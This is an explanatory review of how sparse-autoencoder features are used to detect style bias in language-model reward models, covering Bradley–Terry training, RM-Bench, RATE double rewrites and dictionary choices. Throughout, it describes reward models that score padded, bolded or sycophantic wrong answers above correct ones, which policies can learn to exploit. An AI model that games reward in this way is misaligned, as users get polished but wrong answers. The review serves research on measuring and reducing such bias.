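# Using sparse-autoencoder features to detect style bias in reward models

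## Reward models, style bias and sparse autoencoders

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score instead of text. A higher score indicates a response that people are more likely to prefer. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, so whatever raises the score tends to become more common in what chatbots write. A reward model has a style bias when bold text, bullet points or extra length raise the score, as correct content does. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the reward model's internal activity into thousands of components, some of which respond to recognisable things such as bold markers. Researchers now use these components to look for style bias, but it is hard to tell whether a component that responds to bold text affects the score.

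### From language model to score

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, an activation, for every token. Its last step turns the final layer's activation into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, engineers remove that last step and attach a linear head, which consists of a list of weights w and a constant b:

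r = w·h + b

Here h is the final layer's activation at the last non-padding token of the response. A left-to-right model computes each token's activation from that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can depend on the whole prompt and response. The head multiplies each entry of h by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. *CRISP* (2026), a project on reward models for cultural propriety, uses this formula, initializing the head randomly and training it together with the rest of the network. The standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out.

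The training data are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for which one the judge chose. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual loss from the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden strength e^r, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. Dividing top and bottom by the chosen response's strength leaves a function of the score difference alone:

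P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the judge had chosen the other response, the same scores would give a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31, and training would change the scores much more. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same results, because the loss depends only on the difference. A single score therefore means little on its own, and the constant b cancels in every comparison.

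The best-known use of the score is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model, the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-N sampling uses the score without training the policy, which writes N responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) names data filtering and automated red-teaming (machine searches for prompts that make a model misbehave) as other uses. A fault in the reward model can affect all of these uses.

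### Style bias and where it comes from

Style bias is a change in reward that comes from presentation while correctness and content stay the same. For example, a reward model might score two responses to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" One is a plain sentence naming Canberra. The other has a heading, a bold "Sydney" and two bullet points about the harbour. If the Sydney response scores 2.0 and the Canberra response scores 1.0, the model predicts a 73 percent chance that a judge would prefer the wrong answer.

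That example is invented, but *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a real one involving length. An open reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, scored three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which said the cat illustrates quantum superposition, got 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong and lowered its score by 0.01. The same wrong answer with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics got 4.66. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that is only a 54 percent preference for the longer wrong answer over the correct one, but best-of-N sampling would pick the longer answer from these three every time.

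A wrong answer beating a right one mixes two effects, though: the reward lost through the error and the reward gained through the style. Isolating the second takes a matched pair, two responses with the same content that differ in one style attribute. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, define the gap for formatting as

Δ = r(prompt, Markdown version) − r(prompt, plain version)

where Markdown is the simple markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. The gap can also go the other way. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models penalise long answers, probably because their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. (How to measure such gaps across many prompts is a subject of its own.)

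Why would a reward model learn this? The label on a preference pair records which response won and leaves out the reason. *BiasReducer* (2026) gives the case of a preferred response that is both longer and more confident than its rival. The loss has no way to tell which of the two attributes earned the preference, or whether it was neither. The calculus makes this concrete for the head. On one pair, a training step changes w in proportion to

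(1 − P) × (h_chosen − h_rejected)

so every difference between the two activations goes into the weights, including differences the judge never noticed. In the pair with scores 2.0 and 1.0 the multiplier is 0.27. Over many pairs, attributes that turn up equally often on both sides cancel out, and attributes that lean towards the chosen side accumulate.

Real preference data favor lists and longer responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which underlies many open reward models. When only one response in a pair used list-style structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that responses that won votes on the public comparison site LMSYS Arena averaged 192 words, while losing responses averaged 160. The gap was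 wider on the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge and winning responses averaged 325 words and losing ones 239.

These are correlations, and longer or better organised answers may often deserve to win. Zhang and colleagues also established the direction of cause with an experiment. They removed every training example containing bold text or lists, trained a reward model on the rest, and then trained others after adding small numbers of pairs in which the formatted version beat the unformatted one. Without the additions, the reward model favoured the bold version of a matched pair 57.5 percent of the time. With bold pairs making up 0.7 percent of the data, it did so 88 percent of the time. Adding the same proportion of list pairs raised the preference for lists from 51 to 77.5 percent. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added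 both kinds at once, 0.7 percent bold and 1.4 percent lists, and reported preferences of 89 percent for bold and 92.5 percent for lists. The added pairs differ only in format, so each has an unusually strong effect on the model's style preference. Ordinary pairs should each have a weaker effect, but there are far more of them.

A preference for structure isn't always a mistake, since people like structure too. Of the five attributes that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, reward models and human judges disagreed least about structure, in about 15 percent of cases, and disagreed more than half the time about vagueness and jargon. Averaged over the five, having more of an attribute correlated at +0.36 with reward models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's. The models therefore favored these attributes well beyond what the people who provided their training judgments wanted, by amounts that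 varied between attributes. The definition of style bias above deliberately leaves open how much of a given gap is excessive.

### Why look beyond single neurons

A reward model's scores reveal that a bias exists. To find what accompanies the bias inside the model, we can start with the activation vector and examine its individual entries, called neurons. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, which makes it harder to find one that tracks only bold text.

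*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers an explanation for why one neuron responds to many concepts. A vector with d entries has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore store many more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. The concepts would interfere slightly, but this does little harm when few of them are present at once. This is still a hypothesis for large language models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), and researchers dispute how much neurons mix concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that mixing also occurs when concepts have directions at right angles that don't line up with the neurons. For example, if "bold" lies along (0.7, 0.7) and "polite" along (0.7, −0.7), the first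 neuron responds to both, even though two dimensions have enough room for two concepts.

Working with the whole activation doesn't fix the problem by itself. Subtracting the activation of a plain response from that of a formatted one gives a single vector that combines the effects of headings, bold text, extra tokens and any change of tone. It would be more useful to have a list of the directions that make up an activation, with an amount for each.

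### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that tries to produce such a list. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the activations at one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large learned set of directions, the dictionary. For an activation x, in the form that Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, apply to reward models, the steps are:

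1. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b_pre from x and multiplies the result by a matrix W_enc, which gives one number for each dictionary entry.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of those numbers to zero. Top-K keeps the K largest, so z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)).
3. The decoder multiplies each surviving number by its entry's direction, adds up the results and restores the offset: x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.
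4. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to shrink the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one.

Their dictionary has 16,384 entries, eight times the width of the activation, and K is 64, so any one activation uses about 0.4 percent of the entries.

In a toy example small enough to work out by hand, the activation is x = (2.0, 0.5, 1.0), the offset is zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. The dictionary has four entries with made-up concept names, and K is 2.

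| Entry | Direction | Encoder output | After Top-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, bold markers | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B, arithmetic | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| C, apology | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| D, source code | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.4 | 0 |

The decoder returns 2.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.0, 0.66, 0.88). The errors in the last two coordinates are 0.16 and 0.12, which give a loss of 0.04. Entry C had an encoder output of 0.5 only because its direction overlaps with B's, and the sparsity rule removed that interference.

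The older way to get sparsity is an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the absolute strengths to the loss. Penalizing the number of active entries would be more direct, but as Barez and colleagues explain, that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. With an L1 penalty, an SAE could halve all its strengths and double the length of its directions, which would cut the penalty without making it any sparser. Training therefore usually holds each direction at length one. The penalty also makes the strengths too small, an effect called shrinkage. In the toy example with λ = 0.1, the lowest loss for the bold entry comes at a strength of 1.95 instead of the correct 2.0. A probe that slightly understates everything is tolerable, but shrinkage can also remove weak signals altogether.

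Barez and colleagues describe several other designs that, like Top-K, avoid shrinkage. A gated SAE computes whether an entry is active separately from how strong it is. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each entry, zeroing values below it and leaving those above unchanged. Batch Top-K sets one limit on active entries for a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated activation can use more entries than a simple one. No design is best on every measure, and better reconstruction doesn't reliably improve results in later use.

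### Features as probes

A feature is one entry in the dictionary, with a direction and a strength on each input. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that also have a causal role in the model's behaviour, but most SAE work uses it for any entry that training produces and treats its role as an open question.

Features come without names, so researchers look at the texts on which a feature is strongest and work out what they share, often with a language model's help. Sun and colleagues describe feature 10175 at layer 3 of a public dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. Its strongest examples come from a company announcement and two property listings, and they share the double asterisk that marks bold text in Markdown. GPT-4o-mini had labelled the feature "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", which fairly describes where people use bold but does not mention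 the asterisks. Anyone searching the labels for formatting features would have missed it.

A probe is any measurement on activations meant to detect whether a concept is present. To use a feature as a probe, researchers take its strength at each token and sum or average over the response. They treat the result, the feature reading, as a measure of how much bold text (or politeness, or hedging) the response contains. Fein and colleagues use a simpler difference-of-means probe, which is the direction from the average activation of one group of examples to the average of another. Someone has to choose the concept and collect examples before building this probe. An SAE is attractive because its features exist before anyone has decided which bias to look for.

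A probe can show that information is present in an activation, but not that the model uses it, a limit that Barez and colleagues put at the centre of their advice on probing. In the toy example, suppose x is the final activation h and the reward head has weights w = (0, 0.5, 0.5). The bold feature has a strength of 2.0, the largest of the four, but contributes 2.0 × 0 = 0 to the score. If the first weight were 0.4, the same feature strength would contribute 0.8. The SAE's output is the same in both cases. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by building a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of feature strengths, so each feature's weight can be inspected. Ordinary reward models don't have such a list of weights, and when the SAE sits at an earlier layer, the rest of the model can amplify, cancel or ignore the information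 a feature carries.

So a claim that a feature "detects style bias" bundles together three questions, each with its own kind of evidence:

1. **Does the feature respond to style?** Its reading should differ between the two halves of a matched pair, and do so consistently across topics.
2. **Does it move the reward?** The test is ablation: set the feature to zero, run the rest of the model, and see how much the score changes.
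3. **Does it predict behaviour?** The readings or reward effects should match which responses the reward model ranks first on new prompts, and what a policy writes after training or selection with those scores.

A feature can have a large effect on reward without changing which response scores highest, because the ranking depends only on differences between scores. For example, if all of a policy's responses use bold text to the same degree, a bold-text feature adds about the same amount to each score, so the ranking stays the same.

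## Measuring style bias from scores alone

Researchers can detect style bias from a reward model's scores without looking inside the model. They can correlate the scores with a measure of style such as length, compare the scores of two responses that match in content but differ in style, or test whether a polished wrong answer scores higher than a plain correct one. Any claim that an SAE feature detects style bias has to agree with these measurements, so their weaknesses matter too.

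### Correlation with length

The early evidence was mostly correlational. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets, generated eight answers to each prompt, and correlated score with length within each set of eight. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT (long answers to general questions), 0.67 on RLCD (synthetic dialogue) and 0.55 on Stack (technical questions). The longer answer was preferred in 56, 63 and 60 percent of the training pairs respectively, so WebGPT produced the strongest correlation even though its training data favored longer answers the least.

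They also replaced the learned reward with a formula based only on length, which rose up to a target length and fell beyond it. In comparisons judged by language models, the resulting policy beat its starting policy 56 percent of the time on WebGPT and 64 percent on RLCD. Policies trained with the learned reward won 58 and 63 percent. The judges may have favored longer answers, but that can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave even longer text and won only 48 and 52 percent.

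Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found a similar correlation across 4,000 answers and tried to remove its cause. They trained a large reward model jointly with a small one and combined their outputs. They added noise to the small model's inputs, which made meaning harder to recover but left length easy to detect. They then discarded the small model, and the large model's scores varied less with length.

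A correlation between length and reward can't separate the effect of length from that of qualities that come with it, such as the extra information longer answers often contain. Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers didn't win more often than shorter ones. The correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy on held-out preferences also fell, from 61.5 to 52.6 percent. The original reward model may have learned little except length, or length may have stood in for qualities that people wanted. On RLCD, the same balancing hardly worked, and the correlation stayed at 0.62.

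### Matched pairs and imperfect rewrites

A matched pair avoids the problem if its two responses differ only in style. The score gap is then the causal effect of the style attribute on that answer's score, which researchers average over many answers. Of the three outside measurements, this is the closest to a feature's reward effect, since both are differences in score. Reward models use different scales, so comparing gaps across models requires dividing each gap by the spread of that model's scores.

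The difficulty is in making the pairs. Researchers usually ask a language model to change one attribute of an existing response and nothing else, but the rewriter changes other things anyway. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos without being asked. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice:

1. Take a response that has the attribute, such as a long one.
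2. Ask for a version without it.
3. Ask for a rewrite of that version with the attribute restored.
4. Subtract the score of the first rewrite from the score of the second, and ignore the original.

The rewriter produced both remaining texts, so incidental changes such as fixed typos affect both and should cancel out. For a response that starts without the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it.

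Reber and colleagues tested the method by estimating how much beginning a film review with a vowel changes a reward model's score, an effect that should be about zero. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel and left the others clean. One review with typos scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6, and so did the second, which began with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2.0, all of it due to typos, and comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as they added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

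One of their length examples is harder to interpret. A list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134, a longer rewrite scored 0.174, and a shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.163. The apparent benefit of length therefore drops from 0.040 with one rewrite to 0.010 with two. GPT-4o cleaned up the text in both rewrites ("ssd's" became "SSDs"), which probably explains part of the drop. But the shortened version still explained the first advantage at greater length than the original did, so the two rewrites also differed less in length than intended.

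The proof that errors cancel assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes follow the same distribution in both directions, and that their effect on the score adds to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. The first assumption fits typo correction well but length badly, because lengthening an answer tends to add facts and shortening it tends to remove them. Whether those facts count as part of "length" depends on how the researcher words the instruction. Some attributes also don't apply to every text. For example, when asked for negative sentiment, GPT-4o turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about clothes being "annoyingly the same size".

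On several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller length effects with the double-rewrite method than with a plain comparison of long and short responses. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This may also apply to the correlations above, though their experiments didn't include the 2023 reward models that produced those correlations. They also found that the effect of adding an attribute to responses that lack it can differ substantially from the effect of removing it from responses that have it, a difference that a single average can hide.

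### RM-Bench: polish against correctness

A score gap shows that a reward model favours a style, but not whether the preference is strong enough to make it score a wrong answer above a correct one. To test this directly, Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench, which has a correct and an incorrect response to each of 1,327 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety. Earlier benchmarks often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. RM-Bench mostly uses GPT-4o for both responses. For chat, Liu and colleagues used a prompt full of corrupted sentences to get GPT-4o to insert a factual error, and human annotators checked the result. For code and maths, they sampled answers until they had a correct and an incorrect one, checking code with unit tests and maths against an answer key.

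GPT-4o then produced two plainer versions of each response, one with the Markdown removed and one cut down to a short summary. In the item on Schrödinger's cat, the three correct versions have "superposition" where the three wrong ones have "entanglement". Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons, three in each split:

| Split | Example of a correct response | Example of a wrong response |
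|---|---|---|
| Easy | "Superposition", with a heading and bold text | "Entanglement", in one sentence |
| Normal | "Superposition", in one sentence | "Entanglement", in one sentence |
| Hard | "Superposition", in one sentence | "Entanglement", with a heading and bold text |

Suppose correct content adds 1.0 to the score on average and polish adds s. The correct response then leads by 1 + s on Easy, 1 on Normal and 1 − s on Hard. If s is zero, all three accuracies should be about equal. If s is 1, the average lead on Hard disappears, and the reward model picks the correct response about half the time. A reward model that couldn't recognise correct answers would also score 50 percent on Hard, but it would do no better on Normal. In 2024 the top-ranked model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0 percent on Easy, 74.7 on Normal and 46.6 on Hard, which implies that polish raised its scores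 roughly as much as correctness did.

The overall figure conceals large differences between subjects. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on the older Skywork data and reported its accuracy (in percent) by domain:

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 | 73.2 | 29.9 |
| Code | 73.0 | 52.2 | 29.1 |
| Maths | 88.7 | 60.6 | 21.4 |
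| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 | 98.6 | 96.9 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 | 92.2 | 74.9 |
| Overall | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |

In maths, the polished wrong answer won almost four times out of five, which guessing can't explain. In code, the model barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones when the styles matched, and its Easy accuracy was about as far above 50% as its Hard accuracy was below it. Its code rankings therefore depended mostly on style, or on something that accompanies style. Polish hardly mattered when the choice was between refusing a harmful request and complying, because the content differed so much.

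A model can score high on Hard and still have a style bias. The chat model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5 on Easy and 69.4 on Hard, so it leaned towards plain responses. A reward model that penalised length could produce the same pattern. The difference between the Easy and Hard scores is needed to reveal a lean in either direction.

The best reward models also no longer typically score near chance on Hard. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 26 million curated pairs, and it scored 95.0 on Normal and 86.5 on Hard. A variant with extra relabelled data reached 93.5 on Hard. An earlier 70-billion-parameter model, INF-ORM, had scored 80.0 and 54.0. Much of this improvement may come from recognising correct answers better. If score differences follow a bell curve of the same width in each split, the average lead for correct content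 rose from 0.84 standard deviations in INF-ORM to 1.64 in the newer 8-billion-parameter model. Polish on the wrong answer still reduced that lead by 0.54 standard deviations in the newer model, compared with 0.74 in INF-ORM.

RM-Bench doesn't isolate style perfectly. The detailed versions contain more information than the short ones, and in chat the detailed wrong responses average 406 tokens, compared with 351 for the detailed correct ones, so even Normal pairs are not fully matched in length. The benchmark also covers only length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues noticed that one reward model strongly preferred code without any explanation, a bias that none of the splits was designed to detect.

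### Comparing reward models with people

None of these measurements determines how much preference for style is appropriate. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues addressed this by comparing reward models' preferences with people's on the same pairs. They studied five attributes: length (more words without more substance), structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

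The researchers used 100 questions for each attribute. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from a public chatbot comparison site. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the attribute, and then rewrote the result to remove it. Following RATE, the researchers compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The vagueness pairs needed expert knowledge, so the researchers judged those themselves.

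They tested four reward models trained on Skywork data and calculated two rates. The preference rate, which they call skew, is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the attribute gets the higher score. The disagreement rate, which they call miscalibration, is the share in which the reward model and the human majority prefer different versions. Reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1 percent of pairs and people in 33.7 percent. For jargon the rates were 47.5 and 20.9 percent. Across the five attributes, reward models disagreed with people in 39.4 percent of pairs.

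The disagreement rate has to be read together with the preference rates. The 15 percent disagreement on structure is weak evidence of agreement, because reward models and people each chose the structured version about nine times in ten, and two judges choosing independently at that rate would disagree on only 18 percent of pairs. For sycophancy, the preference rates were also similar, but disagreement was 40.6 percent. Independent choices would have given 50 percent, since people chose the sycophantic version about half the time. The reward models thus favoured agreeable answers about as often as people did, but often in different pairs.

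As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues made new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither response had the attribute, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the original chosen response as the winner. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per attribute, with some ordinary examples added for structure and jargon. The changes, in percentage points with 95 percent confidence intervals, were:

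| Attribute | Preference rate | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. In the new pairs, the attribute always appears in the rejected response, so training lowers the model's preference for it whether or not people like it. The reward models already matched the human preference rate for structure and were slightly below it for sycophancy, so lowering their rates moved them away from human judgment.

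### When style deserves a reward

If people choose the structured version of the same content 90 percent of the time, a reward model that is indifferent to structure will predict their choices badly. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore use the human preference rate as the target instead of 50 percent. This seems right for structure, though an average over prompts can still be misleading, because a list suits a comparison of three phones better than it suits a letter of condolence.

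Human judgments are also a noisy standard. The study counts a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement, and average agreement on the length pairs was 71.9 percent, which implies that people were unanimous on only about one pair in six. Some of the reward models' disagreement with people about length must therefore reflect people disagreeing with each other.

A fuller answer can also be better because of its content. Wang and colleagues found this while trying to remove style bias from the Gemma reward model. They estimated how each training pair affected performance on the three RM-Bench splits, then reweighted the data to make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points. But Easy accuracy fell by 44.1 points on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the correct response is a proper answer and the wrong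 one is a refusal.

They traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred over a refusal less than half as long. The reweighting had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. When they set those weights back to 1 and retrained, the loss shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on Hard remained. Preferring the longer response was correct in those pairs, but it is wrong when the longer response is a padded mistake and the shorter one is correct. A feature that tracks length would respond in both cases, so its activation alone can't distinguish them.

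## Getting a feature dictionary that fits a reward model

Researchers need a dictionary that reconstructs the reward model's activations well before they can look for a length feature or a bold-text feature. The dictionary's features depend on its size and on the model, layer, text and tokens used to collect the activations. If those choices leave a concept out, no feature will track it, however strongly it affects the score.

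### Three ways to get a dictionary

The most direct way is to train the SAE on the reward model itself. For SAFER, Shi and colleagues built reward models from Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using about 102,000 preference pairs on safety, and then trained the SAE in two stages. The first stage used 100 million tokens of general web text, with activations from every token. The second used the preference data, but only the last token of each sentence. Because safety data is scarce, the first stage supplies a broad set of features and the second adapts them. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, also trained on a reward model, built from GPT-J with 6.9 billion parameters. They mixed web text and preference data in a single stage and made a dictionary for each of six layers.

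Zhang and colleagues trained their dictionary before the reward model. To build SARM, the reward model whose score is a weighted sum of feature strengths, they trained an SAE on activations from halfway up a Llama model. They then discarded all the layers above, froze the encoder, and trained the layers below it and a new head on preference pairs. This training changes the activations that reach the encoder, and the loss depends only on ranking the pairs correctly, so a feature may respond to something different afterwards. Zhang and colleagues generated their feature descriptions from the finished reward model, which avoids relying on outdated ones.

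The easiest way is to use a public dictionary. For SteerRM, Sun and colleagues used Llama Scope, a collection of dictionaries for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the base version. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B keep its layers and activation width, so the dictionaries can be applied unchanged. A feature number also refers to the same direction in every reward model of that family, which makes results comparable. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) took the same approach on a larger scale, applying a dictionary of 2.1 million features from the GPT-4o base model to later, post-trained versions.

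| | Source of activations | Layers | Training tokens | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | The reward model | Three-quarters of the way up | Every token of web text, then sentence-final tokens of preference data | 16,384 |
| Riggs and Brinkmann | The reward model | 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20 | Web text and preference data | About 32,000 |
| SARM | The language model before reward training | Halfway up | Sentence-final tokens of web text | 65,536 for the 8B model |
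| SteerRM | Llama 3.1 8B base | 0 to 9, out of 32 | Those of the public dictionary | 131,072 per layer |

Training a dictionary doesn't take much compute at these sizes. Zhang and colleagues put theirs at 40 hours on a consumer graphics card, plus 40 hours on a data-centre card for the reward model. The main reason to borrow a dictionary is convenience, so it matters how much less accurate a borrowed one is.

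### Whether a base-model dictionary still fits

Most of the evidence comes from chat models. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, replaced activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with dictionary reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Dictionaries trained on the base model did almost as well as those trained on the chat model. The paper speculates that fine-tuning mostly changes the weight given to existing features and adds a few new ones that matter little for next-token prediction.

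An average over all text can hide a poor fit on one concept, though. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared Gemma Scope's base dictionaries with versions fine-tuned on chat data. Their overall losses were similar, but the chat dictionaries reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original, against 0.86 for the base dictionaries. This means that about 4 percent of the reconstructed vector's squared length is perpendicular to the original direction with the chat dictionaries, and about 26 percent with the base ones. Chat models learn much of their refusal behaviour after pretraining, so a base dictionary should fit worst there. It could also fit a reward model's learned preferences poorly.

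Reusing a base model's dictionary is harder to justify for a reward model than for a chat model, because a reward model no longer predicts tokens. Sun and colleagues ran the Llama Scope dictionaries on both the Llama base model and a Skywork reward model, and found that reconstruction error and the number of active features "closely match" between the two. This supports reusing the dictionaries, but only on average, because neither measure tests how well they capture the directions that reward training changed.

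### Early comparisons of base and tuned models

Researchers first used dictionaries to study feedback training in 2023, on policies rather than reward models. In *Interpreting Reward Models in RLHF-Tuned Language Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained separate dictionaries on small Pythia language models before and after RLHF. The "reward model" in their title means what the policy has learned about the reward, not a separate network that scores responses.

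The policies learned to complete film reviews positively. The researchers picked the five layers whose weights had changed most and trained two dictionaries of different sizes on each. They kept the ten features per layer that matched best between the two sizes, reasoning that a feature found twice is more likely to be real. They then asked GPT-4 to describe these features. In the smallest model, 21 of the 50 descriptions mentioned film opinions or reviews after tuning, compared with 13 before. In another experiment, the reward came from a list of words with sentiment values. The total sentiment value of the words in the feature descriptions, ignoring sign, was 58.1 for the base model and 90.9 for the tuned one.

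Marks and colleagues doubted their first result because a quarter of a general language model's features are unlikely to be about film opinions. They had collected activations only on film reviews, where a feature for negative opinions in general would look like one for negative film opinions. Style features could be misread in the same way. If every long answer in the text is also a list, nobody can distinguish a length feature from a list feature. The comparison also didn't match individual features across the two models. In a forum post on the same experiments, they proposed producing a dictionary of the differences with an encoder that compresses one model's activations and a decoder that rebuilds the other's.

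Their follow-up, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), dropped the base-model dictionaries and the confusing name. A learned feedback pattern is a change in activations, caused by feedback training, that improves the output by the standard of that feedback. The researchers trained linear probes on the tuned model's SAE outputs to predict how much sentiment reward each word earned. The probes predicted the sign of the reward much better than its size. They got the sign right for 76 to 92 percent of words, but the rank correlation with the true values was 0.093 in Pythia-160M and lower still in two other models. Removing the features that GPT-4 had judged relevant lowered Pythia-160M's average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 and left GPT-Neo-125M's unchanged at 1.43. Marks and colleagues also warn that an SAE can learn features that the model doesn't use, or that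 combine several simpler ones.

### Every token or only the last in each sentence

SAE training normally uses every token. Much of the variation between tokens comes from the word itself and its neighbours, so many dictionary entries represent individual words and short patterns. The full stop at the end of a sentence has little meaning itself, but its activation can contain information from all the text before it. Training only on such tokens should produce more entries for what a whole sentence is doing, such as refusing or apologising.

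Zhang and colleagues tested this on RewardBench 2, an updated version of RewardBench. SARM scored 73.6 with a dictionary trained on sentence-final tokens, 71.5 with one trained on every token, and 68.4 with a randomly initialised layer in place of the encoder. The overall score is an average of six subsets, and more than half of the 2.1-point gain from sentence-final training came from one of them, Ties, which rose from 72.5 to 79.6. Safety fell from 92.9 to 91.3. A smaller SARM scored between 62.5 and 63.9 with five dictionary sizes, in no consistent order, and the gain from sentence-final training is only slightly larger than that 1.4-point range. Like standard reward models, SARM scores a response from its last token, so this test suits a dictionary trained on final tokens.

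In a different test, Shi and colleagues used SAFER's safety features to rank preference pairs, deleted the lowest-ranked ones as likely noise, and trained a new reward model on the rest. If the features track safety well, the new model should do better on RewardBench's safety questions than the original 1B model, which scored 92.3.

| Pairs deleted (1B model) | Every-token dictionary | Sentence-final dictionary |
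|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92.30 | 93.06 |
| 4% | 93.11 | 94.20 |
| 8% | 92.70 | 92.86 |

The sentence-final dictionary beats the every-token dictionary by at most about one point. On the 3B model with 8 percent deleted, they score almost the same, 94.83 for sentence-final and 94.86 for every-token. The main results list 95.95 for the same sentence-final setting, and this discrepancy is as large as the sentence-final dictionary's best lead.

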